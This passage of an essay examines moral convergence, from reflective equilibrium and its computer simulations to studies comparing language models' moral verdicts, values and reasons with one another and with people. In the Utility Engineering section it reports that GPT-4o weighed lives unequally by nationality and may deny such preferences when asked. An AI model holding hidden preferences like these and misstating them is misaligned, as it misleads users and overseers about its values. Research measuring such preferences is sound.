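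In a 2010 paper, the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath separated two questions about where this process leads. One is whether a person with a given set of starting judgments would always reach the same equilibrium. The other is whether people with different starting judgments would all reach the same one. Agreement between people requires each starting point to lead to only one equilibrium, because otherwise two people who share a starting point could reach different ones. But this isn't enough, since different starting points could still lead to different equilibria.

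Kelly and McGrath also worried that someone might start out with the considered judgment that killing at random is morally required. Nothing in the method removes this belief if it fits the rest of what that person thinks. One remedy is to admit only judgments that a person is justified in holding. Defenders of the method mostly reject this, because they think people should decide what counts as justified during reflection, with all the arguments in view. The remedy also makes any later agreement less impressive, since whoever screened the judgments would have produced much of it.

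Rawls left open whether even one person could reach only one equilibrium. T. M. Scanlon suggests that people who reach different equilibria should find where their reasoning diverged and ask who made the better decision there. If neither can find a mistake, both views may be equally justified. Someone who uses reflective equilibrium to justify beliefs can accept that answer, but it doesn't help someone who thinks a moral claim is true because all suitable judges would reach it.

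### A score for reflection

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, made the method exact enough for a computer. They represent a topic as a list of sentences and their negations, together with valid arguments that connect them. A simulated agent has a set of commitments *C*, which are the sentences it currently accepts, and a theory *T*, which is a set of principles from the same list. The commitments may contain a hidden inconsistency, but the theory may not. Each combination of commitments and theory gets a score:

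> Z = α<sub>A</sub>·A + α<sub>S</sub>·S + α<sub>F</sub>·F

*A* stands for account, which measures how well the commitments match what follows from the theory. *S* is systematicity, which is high when a few principles have many consequences. *F* is faithfulness, which falls when the agent abandons commitments it started with. The weights α add up to 1 and determine how much each matters.

The agent first adopts the theory that scores best with its current commitments. It then adopts the commitments that score best with the new theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The score never falls and there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments, so the process always stops. Beisbart and colleagues count the result as a full equilibrium if no other combination scores higher and the commitments are exactly the sentences that follow from the theory.

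Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences from the philosophical debate about runaway trolleys:

1. A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
2. A bystander may turn a trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker instead of five.
3. A bystander must not push a large man in front of the trolley to save the five.
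4. One must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

The agent starts by accepting sentences 1, 2 and 3, with no view on sentence 4. Sentence 4 implies 1 and 3 but contradicts 2. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

To measure account, the program adds 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every sentence on which the theory implies a view and the agent has none. It divides the total by the number of sentences, squares the result and subtracts the square from 1. If the agent adopts sentence 4 as its only principle, the theory contradicts the agent's view about turning the trolley (1) and includes sentence 4, on which the agent had no view (0.3), so A = 1 − (1.3/4)² ≈ 0.894.

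Systematicity is 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of sentences that follow from them)², so a single principle always scores 1. The agent could instead treat its three verdicts as separate principles. These fit its commitments almost perfectly, but only four sentences follow from them (the three verdicts and the denial of sentence 4), so their systematicity is 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75.

| Step | Theory | A | S | F | Z |
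|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a theory | Sentences 1, 2 and 3 | 0.994 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.909 |
| Choosing a theory | Sentence 4 | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| After revising the commitments | Sentence 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

The agent therefore adopts sentence 4. It then does best to accept everything that follows, including that the bystander must *not* turn the trolley. Reversing its original verdict slightly reduces faithfulness, but the total score rises to 0.994, and no other combination scores higher.

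The same agent would have kept its verdict if the weights had been 0.70 for account and 0.20 for systematicity. The three separate principles would then score 0.946 and sentence 4 would score 0.926, so the agent would choose the three principles, reject sentence 4, and stop at a score of 0.95. The equilibrium built on sentence 4 would still score higher, at 0.994, but the agent would never reach it because that requires changing the theory and the commitments together, and the agent changes only one at a time.

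Even with the same weights and starting point, the process can produce different results. Beisbart and colleagues give an example with seven sentences, *a* to *g*. Sentence *a* implies *c*, *d* and *e* and rules out *f*, while *b* implies *e*, *f* and *g* and rules out *d*. An agent that starts with *c* to *g* can build a simple theory on *a* or on *b*, but not on both. The two options score the same, so the program picks one at random. The two possible results have only *e* in common, so two people with the same initial opinions and the same standards could disagree about almost everything without either having made a mistake.

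### How often simulated agents agree

Freivogel ran this model on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, each connecting seven sentences. The sentences had no content, so no particular moral opinion affected the results. He drew two random starting points for each set, which gave 26,000 runs. In 13,621 of them the agent reached at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those runs (77%) had only one possible result. So when an agent reached full equilibrium, its starting point usually determined which one.

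Agents with different starting points agreed much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each agent could reach exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (27%) it was the same one. This figure excludes pairs in which an agent reached no full equilibrium or could reach several, and those pairs would probably have agreed less. But Freivogel chose the starting points at random, whereas real people discussing a moral question usually agree about a lot to begin with. He expects unanimous agreement to be rarer with more agents, which matters for a definition of moral truth that requires every judge to agree.

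Two agents can also come closer without agreeing on everything. Freivogel calls two sets of commitments compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. Among pairs in which both agents reached full equilibrium, 7% were compatible at the start and 31% at the end. Part of this rise comes from agents sorting out their own contradictions, since many of the random starting sets contradicted themselves and such a set isn't compatible with any other. Freivogel also measured how similar the sets were, sentence by sentence. The average rose more modestly, from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

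Much of the convergence seems to come from the preference for simple theories. When Freivogel raised the weight of systematicity to 0.55, the share of pairs with identical results went up from 27% to 34%, and 57% of pairs ended up compatible. When he lowered it to 0.10 and gave faithfulness 0.44, the figures were 15% and 23%. The two agents in a pair shared a set of valid arguments, and they always had the same weights, so they also shared a standard for what makes a theory good. Philosophers such as Annette Baier, who oppose systematic moral theories, would not accept that standard. Those who do accept it still need a reason to think a simpler moral theory is more likely to be true.

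Some critics say that people can use reflective equilibrium to justify anything. To test this, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and started an agent from every set of commitments that didn't include both a sentence and its negation. An agent can accept, reject or ignore each of seven sentences, so there are 3<sup>7</sup> − 1 = 2,186 such sets, leaving out the empty one. For the median set of arguments, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, and there were only 22 different equilibria among them. Reflection therefore ruled out most combinations of views. But in all 30 sets of arguments, every sentence appeared in at least one equilibrium and its negation in at least one other. If one of the sentences had been "factory farming is wrong", some agents would have ended up believing it and others denying it.

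Freivogel concludes that several positions can be justified at once, and that this is far from "anything goes". That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it allows the judges to settle on different answers, and a believer in constitutive convergence needs them to settle on the same one.

### One case at a time

The agents in this model consider every possible theory at once, so agents with the same starting point can diverge only when there is a tie. People usually think about one case at a time, as do the agents in the model from Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023). Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, which might include whether the victim consented. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, the largest share of features on which another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the rule. With four features,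 a rule centred on YYYY (yes on all four) with a tolerance of 0.25 covers YYYY and the four cases that differ from it in one feature.

The agent has intuitions that it should accept or reject certain cases. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent's response depends on its type. "Rule-changers" tend to move the central case, and "tolerance-changers" tend to make the rule stricter or looser. "Peelers" drop the intuition, and "postponers" set the case aside for later. "Randos" choose among these strategies at random.

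Even agents with the same strategy face choices. Suppose a rule-changer's rule is centred on YYYN with a tolerance of 0.25, and it has the intuition that NYYY should count. That case differs from the centre in two places, and the tolerance allows only one. Moving the centre to either NYYN or YYYY would include the case. The agent's choice then affects which later cases conflict with its rule.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran groups of ten agents that did not communicate, using cases with five features, and counted how many different equilibria each group reached. When the agents started with different rules, the average was close to ten, so hardly any two agents agreed. Groups that started with the same rule reached fewer equilibria on average, but they often split up too. Having the same intuitions and the same order of cases as well still did not guarantee agreement. Groups with the same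 starting rule reliably stayed close together only when the agents also had the same strategy, the same view of which features matter most, the same proportion of intuitions, and the same order of cases. Even under these conditions, Randos agreed least.

Agents with more intuitions diverged more, even though they shared those intuitions. Every intuition can conflict with an agent's rule, and each conflict gives two agents a chance to choose differently. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried making the intuitions systematic, so that agents felt drawn to accept only cases with a certain feature. This reduced divergence when at most about a tenth of the cases came with an intuition, but made no noticeable difference above that.

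The model probably exaggerates how far people would drift apart, because its agents can never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter made this simplification to ensure that every agent would reach an equilibrium. A person who sees that an early decision has led to trouble can go back and change it. Still, order affects people too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study in which the order of the cases influenced even professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

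### What changes when agents hear each other

The agents in these simulations never learn that others disagree with them. Freivogel thinks that if people reached very different equilibria, their disagreement would be a reason for them to doubt that they had all finished reflecting. Further reflection might then bring them together or polarise them.

Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) report in *Reflective equilibrium* that Baumgaertner and Lassiter have since added communication to their model. Each agent announces its verdicts to the agents it is connected to, which treat them as precedents, especially when their own rule and intuition conflict. Groups with more connections are more likely to settle on a single rule. But the agents exchange only verdicts, not reasons, so a precedent set by an agent with a misleading intuition can spread as easily as any other. This process is closer to Peirce's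 method of authority for settling belief than to his method of science.

The philosopher Folke Tersman, whose work Brun and colleagues also summarise, suggests that people should stop treating a claim as a considered judgment, and so as a starting point, if others who are just as competent to judge it disagree with them. This would remove many of the differences that reflection tends to preserve. But it would also leave people with less to reason from, and Tersman accepts that several equilibria would then be more likely to fit what remains. In the argument over factory farming, both sides might have to set aside their views on how much a chicken's pain matters, and it isn't clear that their remaining judgments could settle the question.

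### Five language models and a car without brakes

Language models can exchange reasons as well as verdicts. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave five models 1,000 dilemmas based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The models were Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek, none of which is among the strongest of late 2026. Each model first voted privately and gave a reason. If the votes differed, all five saw one another's votes and reasons and discussed the dilemma for up to five rounds, and each could change its vote whenever it spoke.

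The models were unanimous on 36.4% of the dilemmas before any discussion and on 94.7% after five rounds. They resolved 414 of the 636 initial disagreements within the first two rounds. This is far more agreement than the simulated agents reached on their own, but agreeing on one of two options is much easier than agreeing on a whole set of moral views.

The models may have responded to good reasons, given in to the majority, or followed those who spoke early. The evidence fits conformity well. Todorov and colleagues estimated that a model's odds of changing its vote were about 27 times higher if it had started in the minority, after allowing for the type of dilemma, the length of the messages and which model it was. Nearly all the models that changed their votes joined the majority. But the same pattern would appear if most of the models had already noticed the better argument and the others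 came round to it. Since the models saw votes and reasons together, it is hard to know which had the effect.

Some results suggest that the models weren't only following the majority. GPT-4.1 mini changed its vote on 25.4% of the dilemmas but started in the minority on only 16.0%, so it must sometimes have moved away from a majority. Votes were also more likely to change when messages were longer, with each extra 100 words multiplying the odds by about five. The models may have been responding to more detailed arguments, or harder dilemmas may have led to both longer messages and more changes of mind.

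Other results are hard to explain by the quality of the arguments alone. In comparable situations, GPT-4.1 mini's odds of changing its vote were about six times those of Grok 4 Fast. It seems more likely that the models differ in how readily they give way than that one is much worse at judging arguments.

The effect of speaking order is harder to assess. If one model switches early in a round, a three-to-two split becomes four to one before the others have spoken, which could put more pressure on the remaining dissenter. Todorov and colleagues shuffled the order in every round so that no model always went first, but they don't report whether early speakers had more influence.

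The discussions also changed the models' preferences. In its private votes, Llama 3.3 was about 14 percentage points more likely to spare a group of humans than a group of animals. After discussion the difference was 95 points, and it was at least that large for each of the other four models. The average gap between the models' preferences and those of the human participants also rose, from 20.9 to 31.5 percentage points. Todorov and colleagues think that discussion replaced graded preferences with simple rules such as "always save humans".

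Some of this shift may come from combining votes rather than from discussion. If five judges each independently spare the humans in 80% of cases, a majority will spare them in 94% of cases without any discussion. Moving away from average human opinion also does not necessarily mean moving away from moral truth. Todorov and colleagues do not claim that the models' collective decisions were morally worse, and they point out that the human participants had not discussed the dilemmas.

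The experiment measured agreement in verdicts, meaning whether the models gave the same answer. Agreement in grounds is a stronger condition because it also requires the same reasons, and five models could all vote to swerve for five different reasons. It is also doubtful that the agreement would last, since a fresh copy of Llama 3.3 would presumably vote as the first one did before the discussion.

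### What the judges must already share

In all these studies, the judges started with a lot in common. Freivogel's agents accepted the same arguments as valid, so they never disagreed about what follows from what. That is a generous assumption for moral questions, where people often dispute whether a principle applies to a case. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's most successful groups shared nearly everything except the random choices they made along the way. The language models had probably learned from much of the same text.

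Richard Lohse's simulations, which Brun and colleagues describe, also show that starting points matter. Lohse used a version of the model by Beisbart and colleagues to study Rawls's hope that citizens with different moral and religious doctrines could accept the same conception of justice. The simulated citizens accepted the same conception more often when more of their doctrines already implied it. In those cases, reflection helped them find a conclusion that their doctrines already had in common.

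Reflection still led the agent in the trolley example to reverse one of its verdicts, and it reduced hundreds of possible starting points to a couple of dozen equilibria. But it doesn't reliably single out one of those equilibria. Two people might both think it is wrong to cause great pain for small benefits, and both eat cheap chicken. One of them also objects to dogfighting, fur farms and testing cosmetics on rabbits. A general principle against causing pain fits almost everything she believes, so she gives up chicken. The other thinks people may use animals for food, work and medical research. A principle that puts human interests first fits almost everything he believes, so he decides that his rule about pain applies only to people and keeps eating chicken.

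Both of them have followed the method correctly, and repeating it would only reinforce their views. New evidence or a good conversation might change one of their minds, but the simulations don't show that it would. If both count as ideal judges and neither ever changes their mind, on the constitutive view neither is right about factory farming.

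## What language models agree and disagree on

In Todorov and colleagues' experiment, the five models could read one another's votes, so some may have gone along with the majority. Other researchers have put moral questions to each model separately, so the models couldn't copy one another's answers, although they may have learned from the same text. The results seem to conflict, with some researchers reporting that models are converging on one set of values and others finding that models differ from each other, from people, or in the reasons they give.

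### Fitting a scale to a model's preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid strike. The researchers asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only the answer "A" or "B". They asked each question several times in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. They used how often the model picked one outcome over the other to calculate a probability for each pair.

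They then looked for a single scale that would account for all of a model's choices. They assumed that the value a model places on an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

> P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x's mean is one point higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A program adjusts the means and variances until the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible. The match will be poor if the model often prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. For the largest models, the probability of such a cycle was below 1%.

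Each model ends up with a list of 500 means. Mazeika and colleagues compared these lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had more similar lists. They call this "utility convergence" and suspect that the models' overlapping pretraining data explains it, though they didn't test this.

Part of the rise may come from stronger models giving less noisy answers. The weaker models were less decisive and contradicted themselves more, and noise makes two models look different even if their underlying preferences are the same. For ordinary correlations, the measured value is roughly the true value multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of measurements. Two models with a true correlation of 0.9 would have a measured correlation of only 0.45 if both reliabilities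 were 0.5, but about 0.86 if both were 0.95. Fitting a scale to many choices averages out some of the noise, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from noisy answers becoming less common. Many of the outcomes also have little to do with morality, and almost any judge would rather see poverty fall than an asteroid hit the Earth.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. To compare how a model values lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a·ln(N) + b for each country, where N is the number of lives, and found the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves had equal values. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones, though it may deny such preferences if asked directly. These figures are for one model and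 don't show that all models share its ranking. But most of the models expressed similar political views when asked about 150 proposals for US policy. If every model came to weigh lives by nationality, they would agree but still fail Firth's test of disinterestedness.

Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's preferences deliberately. They drew profiles of citizens from US census data, had a language model answer in the role of each citizen, and trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce the resulting spread of choices. The small model's agreement with the majority of this simulated citizens' assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. No actual citizens took part, so the experiment doesn't show what a real assembly would decide. But if several developers trained their models to match the same assembly, the models would come to agree without any new reasons for their views.

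### Care and fairness first

Many researchers use moral foundations theory, in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues sort moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity). They later added liberty. *The Convergent Ethics of AI?* (2025) reports that six leading models all gave high priority to care and fairness and low priority to loyalty, authority and sanctity.

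In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4, to rank the five foundations. Five models gave the same order: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity. The other three each swapped one neighbouring pair. With 120 possible orders, this is very close agreement.

The same models agreed less when they had to make hard choices. All eight approved of a man who steals an overpriced drug to save his dying wife. But when a lifeboat had room for only eight of nine people, four models left the artist behind, three left the grandmother, and Claude left an able-bodied sailor. Seven models would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. Six of those seven would not push a man in front of it for the same result, but Gemini would. Putting care first doesn't determine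 whom a model should save when it can't save everyone. Neuman and colleagues point out that the drug story strongly favours the husband, because the drug is sure to work, the seller is exploiting him, and he has tried every lawful alternative.

How models rank the moral foundations can depend on the format of the question. In *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families chose among six courses of action, one for each foundation. They mostly chose care or fairness and rarely chose sanctity or loyalty. Yet when GPT-4o was shown only the sanctity option, it agreed with it fairly often. It may treat sanctity as a reason but rank it below the others, which a count of first choices would not show. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, concludes that a shared profile need not reflect stable moral beliefs, since models'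 answers can change with the wording or language of the question.

### A common core and opposite priorities

Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, first checked whether models had stable preferences to compare. He gave 39 models the same five questions in 161 rounds. The questions included whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm and whether it is acceptable to restrict people's autonomy for the good of society. In each round, the model had to pick one of 100 combinations of answers to all five. The combinations changed every round, so a model often had to move away from its favourite answer to one question to give its favourite answer to another. A model with stable preferences should not pick combination x over y in one round and y over x in another, or contradict itself through a longer chain of choices.

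Seror compared each model's consistency with that of random choices from the same options. Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95% of the sets of random choices. About two would have reached that threshold by luck (0.05 × 39 ≈ 2), so some of the seven probably have fairly stable preferences, but most models did not reach it.

To look for a common structure, Seror used only the seven models that passed. He mixed about 20 answers from each and sorted the models into types, so that a single set of preferences could explain all the answers within a type. He repeated this with 500 different mixtures. Depending on the pair, two models fell into the same type in 24% to 48% of the mixtures, with an average of 30%. Seror describes this as a shared core with meaningful variation, but "core" seems too strong a word when two models usually ended up in different types. The models looked more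 alike when he estimated their ideal answers, which ranged from 2.2 to 3.06 on a scale from 0 to 5. But the middle of that scale is 2.5, so the models may have agreed mainly in not taking sides.

Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave 52 models up to 50,000 Moral Machine dilemmas each. They estimated how much each of nine attributes, such as the people's age or whether they were crossing legally, changed a model's probability of sparing a group. Like people, many models were much more likely to spare humans than pets and larger groups than smaller ones.

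On other attributes, even models from the same company had opposite priorities. People slightly favour pedestrians over the car's passengers, by 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured pedestrians by 0.5, whereas Claude 3 Opus favoured passengers by 0.4. An early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers by 0.7, and a later version favoured pedestrians by 0.7. This reversal was probably a side effect of some change the developer made in training rather than a result of moral insight.

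### Closer together and further from people

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models from six companies rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). In one, a teenager chuckles at an amputee on the subway. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. A representative sample of Americans had rated the same descriptions in an earlier study. The models tended to be harsher than the average American about violations of care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and impurity. Models from the same company tended to resemble each other, while those from different companies weighted these kinds of violation differently.

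Kirgis concludes that these differences, both among models and between models and people, grow as models become more capable. His results more clearly support the claim about differences between models and people. For almost every company, the larger and newer models were further from the human average, mostly in the same direction.

That is compatible with what Mazeika and colleagues found, because models that change in the same direction can move further from people while staying close to one another. It is harder to reconcile with Ahmad and Takemoto's finding that larger open models were closer to human preferences. But some of the small models they tested had preferences that hardly anyone shares. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, tended to save the smaller group. Perhaps greater capability first brings models closer to people on questions with an obvious answer, and later takes them further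 away on questions that divide people. The two studies also used different human samples and questions, so their results may not reflect the same trend.

The more recent *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents. It scored both groups on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, benevolence, achievement and power. The largest distance between any two countries' populations was 0.484. Most models were further than that from even the country they most resembled, and they clustered tightly at or beyond the edge of the human range. The values that stood out still differed between models. For example, universalism and hedonism stood out in Gemini 2.5 Pro, while achievement and stimulation did in Claude Opus 4.6.

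*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports even closer agreement among models. The researchers collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and wrote five questions about each, with four possible actions that expressed four different Schwartz values. Then they counted how often each of ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose each of the ten values. The counts for any two models correlated at 0.99 or higher. Among 47 people who answered a sample of the questions, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

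The profiles leave out which action a model chose in which case, so two models' profiles can have a correlation of 0.99 even if the models often disagree about particular cases. For example, both could choose the benevolent action a third of the time and never do so in the same case. The people's profiles were also noisier, because each person answered about 107 questions, while most of the models answered all 15,000.

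The average profile of the people also correlated at 0.99 with that of the models. This is compatible with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that models lie outside the human range, because a high correlation only requires the same values to score high and the same ones to score low, while distance also depends on how high and how low. According to Huang and colleagues, the models had much the same order of priorities as people but more extreme scores. A judge who puts benevolence slightly above security and one who puts it far above security could have perfectly correlated profiles and still give different advice to a woman deciding whether to lend her savings to her brother.

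Huang and colleagues also gave the models and the people a standard questionnaire about their values. Their answers correlated only weakly with the values they expressed in their choices (0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people). So two models with similar questionnaire scores may advise the woman differently.

### The same verdict on different grounds

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on reasons as well as verdicts in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. They selected 500 items from ETHICS, a set of moral test questions, leaving out any that a model could answer from word associations or factual knowledge alone. Three people and seven models judged each item. For items about everyday wrongs or excuses for neglecting a duty, they could also choose reasons from a fixed list that included harm, honesty, promise-keeping and respect.

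The three strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, gave the same verdict as most of the human judges on 88% to 89% of the items and agreed with one another on 91%.

To compare two judges' grounds, the researchers divided the number of reasons both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If one judge picks harm and disrespect while the other picks harm and a broken promise, they share one reason out of three, so the overlap is 0.33.

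| Pairs of judges | Overlap in reasons, everyday wrongs | Overlap in reasons, duties and excuses |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.420 | 0.265 |
| Two of the strongest models | 0.687 | 0.478 |
| A person and a model (all seven models) | 0.350 | 0.235 |

Machidon and colleagues stress how little the models' reasons overlap with people's. But people's reasons hardly overlapped more with one another, so the gap exists largely because most wrongs are wrong in several ways and judges may pick any of them. It is more striking that the strongest models agree with one another on reasons so much more than people do.

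People and models still differed systematically in the reasons they chose. In one item, a driver is asked whether he isn't supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and replies, "No because I stole this car." All the people and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. The models responded to the theft, which is the worst thing in the story, but the question was about paying the toll. The models also cited broken promises much less often than people did. A model that treats a broken promise mainly as a cause of harm might approve of breaking one when nobody would be hurt or find out. Its verdicts would then differ from people's in cases that the test left out.

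*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that models may recognise more moral considerations than they mention. For an earlier project, philosophers had listed the considerations that a good analysis should cover for each of several hundred dilemmas. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 discussed the dilemmas, they covered 68% to 72% of the philosophers' considerations. They covered 84% to 89% when Zhu and Lazar asked them to write such lists themselves.

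So a model may have noticed a reason that its answer leaves out. But listing a consideration is easier than giving it the right weight. Mistral 7B, a much weaker model from 2023, covered 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. That suggests the task mostly tests whether a model can produce a long and sensible list. Two judges could write identical lists about factory farming, including the chickens' pain and the price of food, and still reach opposite verdicts because they weigh the items differently.

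### Why the findings conflict

Much of the conflict arises because the researchers compared different things. Mazeika and colleagues compared preferences over a very mixed set of outcomes, while Neuman and colleagues compared rankings of abstract values as well as verdicts on dilemmas. Huang and colleagues compared averages over thousands of choices, and Machidon and colleagues compared verdicts and stated reasons case by case. Models can be nearly identical by one of these measures and far apart by another. Kirgis and Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the models differed from people, and that difference can grow while the models become more alike.

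A model may also give a reason that played no part in its verdict. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 33 also asked for justifications, but none checked whether the justifications were what led to the verdicts. Nearly all the test cases also came with the morally important facts already picked out. Two models that agree about events summarized in a short paragraph might disagree about the same events in a long email thread, because they might notice different things.

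Agreement also depends on how hard the cases are. Models that would probably agree about beating a stranger for fun can still disagree about harder cases. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such cases by taking pairs of values that most people would endorse and generating requests in which a model could not fully respect both. In one request, the user wants an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. The researchers scored the answers of 12 models from 0 to 6 according to how far each answer favoured each value. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 of 300,000 scenarios. That is a low bar, since 12 models form 66 pairs, but most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000 scenarios, nearly a quarter of the total.

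Models that agree on easy cases can still hold different principles. In an invented example, Model A holds that an act is wrong if it causes more suffering than it prevents, whoever suffers, while Model B holds that an act is wrong if it harms a person who has not consented.

| Case | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Beating a stranger for fun | Wrong | Wrong |
| Selling milk that one knows is contaminated | Wrong | Wrong |
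| Stealing a poor family's savings | Wrong | Wrong |
| Setting fire to an occupied house | Wrong | Wrong |
| Forcing a child to work in a mine | Wrong | Wrong |
| Vaccinating a patient who asks for it | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Giving a kidney to a stranger | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Teaching a friend to swim | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Reading a novel on the train | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Keeping hens in cages too small for them to spread their wings | Wrong | Not wrong |

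The models agree on nine cases out of ten. Researchers often use a statistic called Cohen's kappa to correct such figures for chance agreement. Model A answers "wrong" six times and model B five times, so two models answering at random at those rates would agree half the time, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. That still counts as strong agreement, because kappa corrects for guessing but not for easy questions.

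Now replace the novel and the swimming lesson with two harder cases. In one, a man pushes a stranger in front of a trolley to save five people, which model A accepts and model B condemns. In the other, two willing fighters injure each other badly, which model A condemns and model B accepts. The models now agree on seven cases out of ten, although neither has changed its principle. In general, if everyone agrees on a share *e* of the cases, and two models agree on a share *h* of the rest, their overall agreement is

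> e + (1 − e)·h

If 80% of the cases are easy, two models that agree on all of those but only half of the hard ones will still agree on 90% of cases overall. A high agreement score therefore means little until we know how many of the cases reasonable judges dispute.

### The kind of agreement each theory needs

On Firth's theory, keeping hens in small cages is wrong if all ideal observers would disapprove of it, even if their reasons differ. The relevant evidence would therefore be agreement in verdicts on particular acts. Rankings of values and average profiles are of little use, because two observers could have the same profile and still react differently to the cages. A high average rate of agreement doesn't settle any particular claim either, since that claim may be an exception.

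Smith's 1994 theory is more demanding, because it requires all rational agents to want the same thing done in every possible circumstance. Models A and B would fail this test even if researchers had asked them only about the nine easy cases, because they would still want different things done about the hens. On his newer view, ideal agents need to share only two desires, to help other agents and not to interfere with them. Ranking care first may suggest that a model has the first desire but not that it has the second, since it could care a great deal about preventing harm and still be quite willing to interfere with people for their own good.

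For Misak, the question is whether a belief would survive further experience and argument, which a single round of questions can't show. Following Wiggins, she also asks what best explains the agreement, so the judges' grounds matter, but they don't have to be the same. Peirce was impressed that astronomers and physicists got the same speed of light by different methods, and a moral verdict would likewise gain support if judges reached it from separate and equally good starting points. This also holds for anyone who treats agreement as evidence of an independent moral truth. The strong overlap in reasons among the best models could therefore be less reassuring than it looks, if it means that they didn't reach their verdicts independently.

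Habermas wanted people to agree on their reasons as well as their verdicts. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he contrasted a compromise, which the parties can accept for different reasons, with a consensus, in which the same reasons convince everyone. If one person accepts a limit on caging hens because it protects the hens and another because it raises the price of the eggs he sells, they have a compromise. Scanlon's theory also depends on reasons, because a principle fails only if someone has a good enough reason to reject it. Tests that record only verdicts therefore omit the reasons that matter to both philosophers.

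Lewis's theory is about values themselves, so rankings and profiles come closest to the evidence it requires. But in his theory the judges are people, so a model's ranking is at best a prediction of how people would rank values. If the larger models in Kirgis's study give loyalty less weight than Americans do, they may have correctly predicted that Americans would care less about it after imagining the alternatives, or they may just be wrong about Americans, and agreement among the models can't show which.

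Gabriel requires the least agreement about why things are right or wrong, since he wants principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse. Models A and B could easily agree on a rule against selling contaminated milk without discussing why it is wrong. They would still need a rule about the hens that both could accept, and their agreement on the other nine cases does not help them find one.

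## Where the agreement comes from, and when it counts

If models from ten companies all condemn keeping hens in small cages, good reasoning might explain their agreement, but so might shared training. Philosophers asked long before language models existed what must explain an agreement for it to support the shared view.

### What has to explain it

Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, compares ethics with science. Scientists who start with different views sometimes end up agreeing, and the best explanation may be that their shared answer represents how things are. Williams sees no hope of explaining agreement on general ethical questions in this way. He thinks people might well agree one day, but that it would be a mistake to conclude that they were guided there by how things are.

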